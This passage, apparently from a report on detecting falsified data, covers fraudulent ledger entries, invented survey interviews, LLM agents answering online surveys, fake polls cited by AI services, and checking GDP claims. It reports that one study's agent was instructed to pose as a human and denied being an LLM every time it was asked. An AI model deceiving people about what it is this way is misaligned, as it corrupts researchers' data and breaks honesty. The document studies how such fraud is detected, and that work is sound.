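The autoencoder that Gronewald and colleagues trained missed more than half of the 573 altered entries. It flagged only the 1% of entries with the largest errors, about 511, so it could not have caught them all. The Isolation Forest did better. This detector repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each entry from the rest. Unusual entries need fewer splits. When it also received the results of the four rules, it caught all 573 altered entries with 1,881 false alarms. Its precision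 was 23%, compared with 5% for the rules alone.

### AuditCopilot on a simulated ledger

In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs the same kind of task, having them judge each entry and write a short explanation. Their first test used 5,000 entries, 50 of them altered, from the garden-tool ledger, which had been available since 2024. The published precision figures average the precision for altered entries with the precision for clean ones, so the rules appear to have a precision of 53%, although only 50 of their 992 flags (5%) were correct. The table below uses the counts instead.

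| Simulated ledger | Recall | False alarms among 4,950 clean entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal entry rules | 100% | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 100% | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 96% | 12 | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 68 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 78 | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 98% | 685 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 98% | 711 | 6% |

Mistral 8B's strong result is little evidence that it can recognise a false entry, because the prompt listed the rules each entry had met and instructed the model to flag an entry only if it met two or more. A few lines of ordinary code could do that without error, so the test measures how well a model follows a counting instruction. The instruction was also ambiguous, because each entry has two or three lines and a model might count the same rule once per line. This may explain some of the gap between 12 false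 alarms and 711.

### AuditCopilot on a real ledger

The second test used 5,000 transactions from a real company's anonymised books. Nobody knew which of them were false, so Kadir and colleagues labelled 329 as anomalous using journal entry rules that the company had approved. Instead of a counting rule, the prompt this time gave the model the Isolation Forest's result for the transaction and statistics about the whole ledger, such as the median amount and each user's number of transactions.

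| Real ledger | Recall | False alarms among 4,671 other transactions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 96% | 719 | 30% |
| Gemma 7B | 78% | 32 | 89% |
| Mistral 8B | 90% | 468 | 39% |
| Gemma 2B | 98% | 740 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 1,369 | 17% |

These figures measure how closely each method agreed with the rules. If a model had flagged a fraudulent payment that met none of the rules, that flag would have counted as a false alarm. The results are therefore not evidence that LLMs find fraud better than rules do.

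Kadir and colleagues also tested the models with parts of the prompt removed. Without the Isolation Forest's verdict, Gemma 7B's false alarms rose from 32 to 1,973. They concluded that the verdict is crucial for precision, but the two other models in this comparison raised somewhat fewer false alarms without it. The statistics had a more consistent effect. With neither the verdict nor the statistics, Gemma 2B found only 7% of the labelled transactions and Gemma 7B 22%, which makes sense because nobody can tell whether a payment of 8,000 is unusual without knowing the other payments.

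The researchers preferred small models they could run themselves because the ledger was confidential. Much stronger models are now available and would probably follow the counting rule more reliably. But a better model would not fix the second test, which needs entries that somebody has confirmed to be false.

### Ten thousand false alarms

If a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks a ledger of one million entries, it will flag about 10,000 clean entries. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to clear them. If 100 of the million entries are false and the detector catches 80 of them, about one in 126 flags will be correct.

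In a ledger of about a million entries, the four rules would produce about 200,000 false alarms at the 20% rate they had on the simulated ledger. The 0.13% rate that Schreyer and colleagues reached on their first ledger would produce about 1,300, which a small team could check against invoices and bank records.

Most of the flagged entries will be rare but genuine. Schreyer and colleagues reviewed the entries that their network had flagged in addition to the fake ones they had planted, and found mostly suppliers and currencies that the companies seldom used. Others were mistakes, such as a wrong account or a missing currency. A few were odder, such as goods sent to a regular client but booked to another company in the group, and rent payments that differed slightly from the usual amount. Auditors told them that a rare value tends to indicate an error, while an unusual combination of common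 values more often deserves suspicion. But a company will also produce new combinations when it legitimately changes how it does business.

### False entries that look ordinary

It is harder to stop an autoencoder from missing false entries than to stop it from flagging real ones, because its score depends only on what the entry contains. If a wholesaler's usual clerk records a fictitious sale during office hours, for an ordinary amount and to the same accounts as other sales, the entry will get the same score as a real one, and no threshold can separate them.

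False entries can also look normal if there are enough of them. Schreyer and colleagues assume that false entries are rare, and train the network on the same ledger it checks. Half a million similar entries a year would break that assumption, and the network would probably learn to rebuild them accurately. Training on earlier, honest years would avoid this, but the SEC alleged that HealthSouth began inflating its earnings soon after its shares started trading in 1986.

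Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* that a neural network trained on a company's real ledger can generate fake entries that match its normal patterns. They argue that rule-based and statistical tests would probably miss such entries. They gave examples but did not run the tests on them, so their work does not show how far recall would fall. The argument is still convincing, because the generator learns the same regularities that a detector uses to decide what is normal.

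As with the wholesaler's fictitious sale, evidence from outside the company can still expose such entries. In mid-2002, HealthSouth's books showed over $300 million in cash that the company did not have. Its staff produced false reconciliations to hide the difference, but they could not change the balances in the banks' records.

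## Detecting invented interviews and survey answers

An auditor can check a cash balance against the bank's records, but surveys often collect facts that nobody else has recorded. Finding respondents again to check their interviews is expensive, so survey organisations start by looking for signs of invention in the answers themselves. They have more data to examine than auditors do, because an interview can have more than a hundred answers and a ledger entry has only a handful of fields.

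### Why invented interviews look different

An interviewer who invents an interview wants to be paid without doing the work and to avoid getting caught. *How to Catch a Falsifier* (Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova, 2022) lists the patterns these two motives should produce.

| Pattern in invented interviews | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Short duration | There is nobody to read the questions to |
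| Few follow-up questions | Some answers open a further set of questions, which takes time |
| Middle answers on scales, few extreme ones | Extreme answers might contradict each other |
| Little variation between interviews | The interviewer keeps imagining the same typical respondent |
| Few blanks on multiple-choice questions, many on open ones | Ticking a box is easy, but making up a sentence is work |
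| Few round numbers | Real people round their income or working hours |
| Missing telephone numbers and email addresses | The office cannot call to check |
| A very positive rating of how the interview went | A cooperative respondent attracts no attention |

If a survey asks for enough numbers, poor agreement with Benford's law is another sign of invented answers. Each of these patterns also has innocent causes (an experienced interviewer may work fast, for example), so researchers usually combine many indicators.

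### Three falsifiers among 98 interviewers

Schwanhäuser and colleagues tested the indicators on a 2016 survey of refugees in Germany, in which 98 interviewers had completed 4,816 individual interviews. The survey organisation's routine checks had exposed one interviewer who invented all 289 of hers, or 6% of the total. A wider investigation, which included recontacting respondents, confirmed two more falsifiers, with 46 and 16 interviews. Those two began inventing whole interviews only in the second half of the fieldwork.

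For each interviewer, the researchers calculated 32 indicators, each an average over all of that person's interviews. They then combined the indicators in two ways. The first was cluster analysis, which sorts interviewers into groups with similar values. It measures the distance between interviewers j and l across all the indicators:

distance = √( Σ (x_jk − x_lk)² )

Here x_jk is interviewer j's value on indicator k. The program starts with each of the 98 interviewers in a separate group. At each step, Ward's method merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. The analyst decides when to stop. Two standard indexes for making that decision gave different results, one indicating two groups, of 68 and 30 interviewers, and the other four groups, of 42, 26, 25 and 5. The researchers chose four because they expected falsifiers to be a small minority. The group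 of five had suspicious values on most indicators and included all three falsifiers.

The second method is simpler. It standardises each indicator, so that an interviewer's value becomes the number of standard deviations from the average interviewer, with the sign set so that positive always means suspicious:

z = (interviewer's value − average) / standard deviation

If interviews last 50 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10, an interviewer who averages 30 minutes gets a z of +2 for duration. The method adds the 32 z values into one score and flags anyone whose score is far above the average. This catches interviewers who are slightly unusual on many indicators. If the indicators were independent of each other, the sum would have a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7, and someone 0.35 standard deviations above average on every indicator would reach a cut-off of two standard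 deviations. Many of the indicators overlap, so in practice an interviewer would have to be further above average to be flagged.

| Method | Falsifiers caught, of 3 | Honest interviewers flagged, of 95 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward's method, two groups | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Ward's method, four groups | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Single-linkage, a clustering method suited to finding outliers | 3 | 3 | 50% |
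| Summed score, cut-off at 1.75 or 2 standard deviations | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Summed score, cut-off at 2.25 standard deviations | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The best settings had a false positive rate of 2.1%, yet two of the five people they flagged were honest. Both had conducted fewer than five interviews, and an average over so few respondents can be extreme by chance. Excluding interviewers with very few interviews would have removed both false alarms, but it would also let a falsifier avoid detection by submitting only a few.

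The stricter cut-off unexpectedly made the result worse. It still flagged the two honest interviewers but cleared two of the three falsifiers, including the woman who had invented 289 interviews. The published table gives the miss rate at this cut-off as 40%, but two of three is 67%. The 40% is probably an error, because the other figures in the same column, such as an accuracy of 95.9%, fit two misses out of three.

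Even with the cut-off at two standard deviations, one of the two borderline falsifiers sometimes fell below it when the researchers left out a single indicator, such as the one for rounding. They recommend a lenient cut-off followed by repeat interviews, which is sensible when checking a flag takes a few phone calls and missing a falsifier compromises 6% of the data. Catching all three falsifiers is also compatible with a true recall as low as about 30%, because the sample is so small.

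Of the 32 indicators, 27 pointed in the predicted direction. Individually, middle answers best separated falsifiers from honest interviewers, and interview length ranked sixth. The number of follow-up questions, which falsifiers might be expected to reduce to save time, ranked 27th. Schwanhäuser and colleagues give more emphasis to the time measures, which dominated when all the indicators entered one model. But two of those measures overlap so much that their large weights mostly cancel out.

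Response rate was not among the 32 indicators, but comparing it across interviewers would have singled out the woman with 289 invented interviews. She reported completing interviews at 86% of her households, while honest interviewers had a response rate of 48%. The comparison would have missed the falsifier with 16 interviews, whose rate was 42%.

### Interviewers who learn from real answers

Most of these indicators detect shortcuts, so they should work less well against interviewers who put some effort into fabrication. Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied such interviewers in *How Worried Should We Be?* They ran a national survey in Venezuela in late 2016 and early 2017, during shortages and unrest, and audited every interview as fieldwork proceeded. The interviewers' devices recorded locations, timings, parts of the conversation and a photograph from the front camera, which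 in one case showed the interviewer in bed.

The team cancelled more than 650 of 1,500 interviews and judged 460 of them to be invented. Forty-six of the 79 interviewers had invented at least one. On average, each of these 46 conducted 21.5 real interviews and invented 10 before the team dismissed them. Half had done at least five real interviews before inventing one, so they had some idea of how people were answering.

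To see what lazier falsification would have looked like, the researchers paid ten students to rush through the questionnaire, and had a program fill it in with random answers and then with answers near the middle of each scale. In all three cases, the average answer differed significantly from real interviews on 68% to 87% of 113 questions. The answers that the Venezuelan interviewers had invented differed significantly on 12% to 49%, depending on how strictly the researchers corrected for making so many comparisons. These invented answers varied less than real ones on 82% of the questions, but the differences were mostly small.

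The summed score and the clusters would also have had trouble in Venezuela, because both compare each interviewer with the others and more than half of these interviewers were falsifying. Schwanhäuser and colleagues warn that clustering may fail without an honest majority for the falsifiers to stand out from. The Venezuelan interviewers were caught mainly through sound, location and timing, which are harder to fake than answers. Interviewers do try to get round these checks, though. In their work on surveys more generally, Castorena and colleagues have caught interviewers changing their voices on recordings to pose as respondents and discussing how to avoid location monitoring.

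### Copied interviews and the 85% rule

A supervisor or a survey company can falsify data by copying real interviews and changing a few responses in each. The copies keep the normal relationships between answers, so they pass most of the tests above. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) proposed a test for such copies in *Don't Get Duped*. A program compares each respondent with every other respondent and records the highest share of identical answers as that respondent's score. If Anna gives the same answer as Ben to 75% of the questions and as Carla to 25%, Anna's score is 75%.

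Kuriakose and Robbins treated a respondent as suspicious if more than 85% of their answers matched those of another respondent, and a survey as probably falsified if more than 5% of its respondents were suspicious. They based the 85% threshold on 100,000 simulated surveys of 1,000 people answering 100 yes-or-no questions, in which the highest match averaged 66% and never exceeded 85%. In two respected American survey series, fewer than 0.05% of respondents exceeded the threshold. The researchers then tested more than 1,000 public data sets and concluded that nearly one in five widely used international surveys contained too many near-duplicates.

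The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that also conducts international surveys, disputed this in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016). The paper objected first to the reasoning. Kuriakose and Robbins had noted that two people with a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will agree on all of them less than 1% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.6%). But the rule requires agreement on only about 85 questions. The same two people agree on 95 questions on average, and on at least 85 over 99% of the time.

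However, a 95% chance of agreement is extreme. If a share p of the public answers yes, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which reaches 95% only when about 97% of the public gives the same answer. The example therefore shows an error in the argument, but Pew's simulations and polls are better evidence of how honest surveys behave. In Kuriakose and Robbins's simulations, opinion was apparently split evenly on every question, which makes chance agreement as rare as possible.

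| Survey data | Questions | Respondents with a match above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated yes-or-no answers, opinion evenly split | 100 | 0% |
| Simulated yes-or-no answers, opinion split differently on each question | 60 | 15% |
| The same | 20 | 91% |
| Real American election survey, only questions with two to four options | 80 | 25% |
| Pew political poll, July 2015 | 52 | 13% |
| Pew study of political polarisation, 2014, with 10,000 respondents | about 30 to 50 | 39% |
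| Mormons in Pew's 2014 religion study | 41 | 39% |
| Jews in the same study | 41 | 1% |

The simulated rows and the election survey show medians for samples of 1,000. Pew had little reason to suspect falsification in its own polls, because supervisors monitored the telephone interviews live. Matches become more common when a survey has fewer questions, fewer possible answers, more respondents or a population that agrees on more. The rule therefore has no fixed false positive rate, and a 20-question patient satisfaction survey would almost certainly fail it. Deleting the flagged respondents could also do harm, because in the religion study it would remove two in five Mormons and hardly any Jews.

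Robbins answered in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that the 85% cut-off "is not a magic number" and that he and Kuriakose had never meant it for every kind of survey. He accepted that Pew's religion study was a false alarm, and stressed that a flag calls for investigation. He also reported as successes that the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, had used the program to find a small group of invented interviews, and that another project had discovered it had published the wrong data file.

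After this concession, the headline figure of one in five has little support, because it counts surveys flagged at a threshold that honest surveys can exceed. The program is still useful for comparing results within one survey. If one interviewer's respondents resemble each other far more than the respondents of colleagues who asked the same questions in the same district, the number of questions and local opinion can't explain the difference. An AI agent that applied the 85% rule to every survey would wrongly flag honest ones, as it would if it applied Nigrini's fixed threshold for digits.

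The test also detects only copying. When Castorena and colleagues ran the program on the invented Venezuelan interviews, no interview reached 85%. The invented interviews resembled other interviews slightly more than real ones did, but the people who faked them had made up new answers.

### Whether false interviews change the results

Earlier studies suggest that falsified interviews rarely exceed 5% of a large survey. Castorena and colleagues measured the effect of a much higher share, about 28%. They could do this because they had replaced the invented interviews with real ones while the survey was still running. They matched 420 invented interviews to real ones with people of the same sex, age group and area, then compared the clean survey with a version that contained the invented interviews.

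Average answers differed significantly between the two versions on at most 13% of the questions, typically by about a tenth of a standard deviation. For 7 of 49 questions also asked in an earlier survey, the falsified version would have changed the conclusion about whether opinion had shifted since 2014, in each case because the result was close to the significance threshold. Two standard statistical models, one of support for democracy and one of political tolerance, gave broadly the same results with either version. A smaller set of 116 probable inventions from a survey in Peru led to similar conclusions.

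This is reassuring for political scientists, who mostly study relationships between answers, but less so for a ministry that uses survey averages to divide money between regions. One region's false interviews are diluted much less when the ministry looks at that region alone. The interviewers also knew the researchers were monitoring them, so they may have fabricated more carefully than usual.

*Fraud in a population-based study of headache* (Ahmed, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes how interviewers for a health survey in Pakistan invented about 840 questionnaires around the city of Multan. The false data put the prevalence of migraine at 51%, while a repeat survey with new interviewers found 25%. Including the false data would have doubled the apparent need in Multan and, if 25% was also right for the rest of the country, raised the national figure to about 30%. It would also have hidden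 the worst-affected patients, because only one person in 842 in the false data had headaches on 15 or more days a month, while the real share was 12%.

These interviewers did not know what the data should look like. In their sample, 70% of the respondents were men and 65% were in their forties, compared with 50% and 21% in official population figures. The differences from other regions raised suspicion, and on a surprise visit the researchers could find only one of the addresses they had selected at random. A falsifier who knew the census could have matched the ages and sexes, but the addresses would still have been missing.

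### A respondent that passes the attention checks

Online surveys have no interviewer. Companies recruit people to answer questionnaires for small payments, and researchers screen out careless ones with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Short duration and repetitive answers have also helped identify bad responses, because careless people and simple bots save effort much as dishonest interviewers do. An LLM can produce long, varied and consistent answers at almost no cost, which makes these signs much less useful.

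*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a survey-answering agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The agent answered as a person with an invented age, income, education and home state, and kept a record of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Its answers were also consistent with one another. It reported higher rents when its invented income was higher, and as an 88-year-old mother of three, it reported spending no time at children's sports matches because her children had grown up.

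The agents showed a few signs of being machines. They named 75% of American state capitals correctly, which is too good for the general public, although agents whose invented personas had little schooling named only 30%. But attention and consistency checks were bound to fail, because an LLM reads the question and reasons about its earlier answers. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's study, gives the example of an agent that can discuss a shampoo fluently without ever having used it.

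Westwood concluded that the threat to online research was "potentially existential". Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that he had treated three different risks as one. In the first, a person asks an LLM for help with some answers. In the second, an agent completes a survey after someone gives it the link. In the third, an agent keeps its own account on a survey platform, passes the identity checks and takes many surveys without being noticed. Westwood's experiment tested the second risk, and the third is much harder to carry out. They also objected that he had not released his code, so nobody could repeat the test.

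The journal rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the critics works for Prolific, a platform that recruits survey participants, and Rothschild has advised it, so they have an interest in the reputation of online surveys. They are still right that what an agent can do in a test is little evidence of how many respondents are agents. Several studies have since tried to measure that number.

### How many answers come from AI

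For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Andrew Gordon of Prolific, Rothschild and five colleagues surveyed 5,200 people recruited through ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and more like those of older scripted bots than those of LLMs. Differences between platforms in the quality of human participants mattered several times more than the flagged respondents did.

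According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders cannot examine it. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With only 124 human surveys, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rates of 1% or less on those platforms could therefore all be false alarms, and the real problem there would be even smaller. A more serious worry is that the detector may miss agents unlike the five kinds in the trial.

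Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher numbers. The preprint of their study reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Some of the online failures must also be humans. If q is the share of respondents who fail, r the tests' recall and f the false positive rate, the share who are really agents is

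b = (q − f) / (r − f)

With perfect recall and f at 2.4%, the range becomes roughly 4% to 40%. This range assumes that people at home fail as rarely as people in a supervised room, but distraction or browser extensions could make them fail more often. Both studies found that platforms differ enormously, but they disagree on how bad the worst ones are. Readers of an online survey therefore need to know where its respondents came from.

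In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to the times when those workers took surveys. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, with no detectable increase over the period. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

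The 1% figure may be too low because it excludes other chatbots, which most of the donors also used, and because people who cheat on a large scale may be less willing to donate their histories. It could also be too high, since all 408 donors were weekly ChatGPT users and a typical worker might use it less. The classification was done by an LLM, which agreed well but not perfectly with human judgements on 100 submissions.

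Earlier estimates of AI use by participants in online research ran from 0% to 35%, partly because they came from different tasks. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use near a third in writing-heavy tasks. In a pilot survey on Prolific in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have wanted a translation or a spelling check, so this is an upper limit more than an estimate.

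### Catching AI-written answers

Researchers who paid for the surveys almost never noticed when workers used AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that they approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases workers used AI even though the instructions clearly prohibited it, and all of them were paid.

Prolific offers researchers an optional detector for AI help with open-ended answers, and calls it effective in *Authenticity checks*. But if AI had helped with only 1% of answers, a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would be wrong about half of the answers it flagged. Prolific's detector also doesn't check multiple-choice questions or ratings, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved such answers.

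Short answers give a detector little text to judge. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, note that detectors are unreliable even on longer texts. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) examined suspicious responses in several surveys, also reports limitations of automated detectors, and concludes that manual inspection is still important. Human reviewers can be wrong too, since they usually cannot confirm who wrote an answer.

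Agents that complete the whole survey leave other traces in how they click, type and move through the pages. Early in 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agents take the same survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. A log of attempts to paste text caught two agents in every run and never caught the other seven. A checkbox hidden from human visitors caught one agent in 3% of its runs and another in all of them.

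Open-ended answers separated agents from people best. The agents' free associations with the words "artificial intelligence" were much further from the human average than their ratings or response times were. This comparison is between groups, so it gives no false positive rate for individual respondents. The agents were ordinary products that nobody had adjusted to pass the checks, and newer models probably write more like people. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, while human participants earned £0.75. Low pay has been one of the main reasons to expect few agents, but that protection is disappearing.

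Xu and Malkin found that browser agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take surveys meant for humans. But Westwood's agent, which was instructed to pose as a person, denied being an LLM every time it was asked in the survey.

Whole data sets might show patterns that single answers do not. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that AI-generated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Interviewers who invent answers produce similar stereotypes and low variance. An analyst could look for both patterns by comparing the data with an earlier survey of real people, but the comparison would not reveal a few AI agents among a thousand people.

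Checking who the respondents are isn't enough either. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but that no single method did so reliably. The study tested attention checks, an automated screening service and matching against voter records on 11,114 American adults, according to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026).

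### Invented polls in AI answers

All of these tests need the individual answers, but an AI adviser usually gets only a percentage from a report or a news page.

In August 2026, a polling firm confessed to faking results in two prominent American election races and called the operation a social experiment (Neal Rothschild, *Synthetic everything is warping America*, Axios, 2026). In October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls made a similar admission, saying it had no "real data behind the vast majority of our releases". By then several poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had picked up its numbers.

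Innovating for the Public Good monitored how seven search and AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answered voters' questions about 63 races (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). Polls from Wedgewood, a firm that had been publishing since June, appeared in the answers about 15 of those races. On 15 October, Wedgewood shared its raw data with FiftyPlusOne, a poll aggregator, which examined the data and asked for comment. The firm confessed on 20 October.

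## Comparing official figures with independent measurements

An AI adviser that has only a published figure, such as one of Wedgewood's percentages, can still compare it with an independent source.

Suppose a clinic serving an area of 7,000 people reports 412 births in a year. If comparable districts have about 30 births a year per 1,000 people, the expected number is about 210.

gap = reported figure − predicted figure = 412 − 210 = 202

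If a clinic reports 200 more births than the population estimate predicts, it may have invented them. But the estimate may also be ten years out of date, or women from other areas may prefer this clinic. The timing of the gap can help distinguish between these explanations, though its size does not. For example, an outdated census would not explain why the gap starts to grow when a ministry begins paying clinics for each birth. Researchers therefore check whether the gap is largest, or starts to grow, where the reporter gains most from lying. They have done this for economic growth, provincial output, vaccinations and air pollution.

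| Reported figure | What researchers compared it with | When the reporter gains most from lying |
|---|---|---|
| National GDP growth | Light that satellites record at night | When a government wants to look successful and faces few checks |
| Output of Chinese provinces | Value-added tax receipts | When officials have growth and investment targets |
| Children vaccinated | Household surveys | When aid depends on the reported number |
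| Air pollution in Chinese cities | The smooth spread of readings that honest monitoring should produce | When a reading is slightly over the limit |

### Economic growth and night lights

A growing economy usually gives off more light at night. Governments report their own GDP, but a finance ministry can't easily change what a satellite sees. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, compared the two for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He estimated the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, which is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. He also let it vary with how authoritarian a country was, according to an index by the advocacy group Freedom House. In simplified form, his equation is

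ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + (a + b × autocracy) × ln(light)

The country effect absorbs lasting differences, such as a habit of leaving office lights on, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect all countries, including changes in the satellites. If all governments reported honestly and light followed output in the same way everywhere, b would be zero. It was positive, meaning that the same growth in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, published under the same title, gives the example of true growth of 2% reported as 2.7%. After 20 years at those rates, reported GDP would be about 15% too high.

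Autocracies differ from democracies in many ways, so b alone is weak evidence of lying. Martinez therefore looked at incentives and found that the difference was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. For example, it appeared only after countries had become too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Before that point, reporting a low income helped them qualify.

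Martinez's result applies to autocracies as a group and does not identify which ones exaggerate. An exaggeration of 0.7 percentage points is small compared with the error in predicting one country's growth from its night-time lights. If that error had a standard deviation of 3 points, a test that flagged every country whose reported growth exceeded the prediction by at least 0.7 points would flag half of the exaggerating countries and 41% of the honest ones. Martinez could detect the pattern because he averaged over about 4,000 observations.

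### Why light is not the same everywhere

The most serious objection is that the relationship between light and output varies between economies. Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026, *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*) compared light in satellite images with local GDP or income in five countries. In Italy and the United States, and roughly in Brazil, a place with 10% more light per square kilometre had about 10% more output. In Indonesia and Kenya, its output was higher by substantially less than 10%. Much of Kenya's output comes from farms, which can produce more without emitting more light.

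Random variation in the lights matters too, even if light follows output in the same way everywhere. Fiaschi and colleagues show that for small areas the estimated elasticity is

estimated elasticity = μ × (1 − κ)

where μ is the true elasticity and κ is the share of the variation in light that has nothing to do with output. If κ were 40% in democracies and 19% in autocracies, the estimates would be 0.60μ and 0.81μ. Autocracies would appear to exaggerate by 35% even if no government had lied. Adding up small areas into larger ones changes the estimate again by pulling it towards 1, so results for towns do not automatically apply to countries.

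This is an illustration, and there is no reason to think that lights are so much noisier in democracies. A difference in noise would also not explain Martinez's evidence on incentives, because noise in the lights should not depend on whether a country qualifies for cheap loans. His conclusion that autocracies exaggerate is therefore more convincing than the exact figure of 35%.

In *Blinded by the Light*, Roger also found that the relationship varies a lot between countries, and used a machine-learning algorithm to identify the factors behind the differences. This improves country estimates, but the algorithm needs reliable GDP figures from somewhere for training. Fiaschi and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating the relationship locally. If a country is suspected of inflating its GDP, however, the local figures available for calibration are the ones in doubt.

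*ReGNL* (2022) presents a machine-learning model that predicts GDP from night lights, and suggests using such models to check governments that inflate their figures. A model trained on those inflated figures would learn the inflation. It could still detect a government that began to exaggerate more, but not one that had always exaggerated by the same proportion.

### Russia's wartime economy

Russia reported that its economy grew by about 13% between 2020 and 2024. *Russia's economy is much worse than it seems* reports that in May 2026 Sweden's foreign minister cited a Swedish analysis of night lights, which estimated that the economy shrank by 8% instead. If Russia overstated its growth by 35%, Martinez's average for autocracies, its true growth would have been nearly 10%. The Swedish estimate therefore implies a far larger distortion than autocracies usually produce.

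Lights may be an especially poor guide here. LED street lamps emit much of their light at blue wavelengths that the newer satellite sensors cannot detect, so a city that replaces its old lamps with LEDs looks darker from space. A factory that switches from cars to shells may add to GDP without adding any light. Sweden also supports Ukraine and has an interest in showing that Russia is weak.

Other evidence also casts doubt on the official figures, though it doesn't necessarily imply as large a gap. Executive Digest's *A economia russa parece resistir nos números* (2026) describes a study of night lights in more than a thousand Russian cities, which concluded that economic activity had slowed significantly since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A slowdown is a much weaker claim than an 8% contraction. The Moscow Times' *Russian Economists Raise Questions Over Industrial Output Data* (2026)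 cites economists who point to a growing gap between official industrial output and independent estimates. An AI adviser asked about Russia's growth would do better to report this range than to replace 13% with −8%.

### China's provincial accounts and tax receipts

China's provinces estimate their own GDP, and their estimates often add up to more than the national total. Officials have reason to inflate them, because growth counts towards promotion. *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (Ni and Jiang, 2024) models 287 Chinese cities, with the amount of falsification depending on how long a politician's career is and how hard real growth is to achieve. When Li Keqiang, later China's premier, ran Liaoning province, he reportedly preferred data on electricity use, rail freight and bank loans to GDP figures.

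China's national statistics bureau knows that the provinces' figures are inflated and adjusts them downwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, examined whether it adjusts them enough. The adjustments have averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. On the production side, the discrepancy between local and national figures came entirely from industry, and on the spending side it came from investment. Local governments have targets for growth and investment, so this is the pattern one would expect if officials were exaggerating to meet them.

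Chen and colleagues re-estimated the output of industry, construction and trade from value-added tax. A company pays this tax on its sales and deducts the tax paid to its suppliers, so the amount depends on the value the company adds, which is also what GDP measures. A local official can simply report a higher output figure, but a higher tax figure has to be matched by money. As a further check, they predicted GDP from several local indicators that local governments were less likely to manipulate.

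"A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts" found that the provinces' figures became less accurate after 2008, but the National Bureau of Statistics did not increase its adjustments to match. The paper estimates that annual growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points below the official rate. An earlier version gave 1.8 points for 2010 to 2016. Over eight years, a gap of 1.7 points a year would make the economy about 12% smaller than reported. Official growth averaged a little over 8% a year, so the overstatement is about a quarter of estimated true growth, not far from the average Martinez found for autocracies.

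Tax receipts understate output because companies evade tax, and if evasion grew, accurate growth figures would look exaggerated. China also extended the tax to service companies between 2012 and 2016, which raised revenue without any change in output. Neither problem explains why the discrepancy between local and national figures was concentrated in industry and investment.

*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source (2025)* uses a cruder comparison for individual Chinese cities, as a check on its main measure:

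difference = rank by night light − rank by reported GDP

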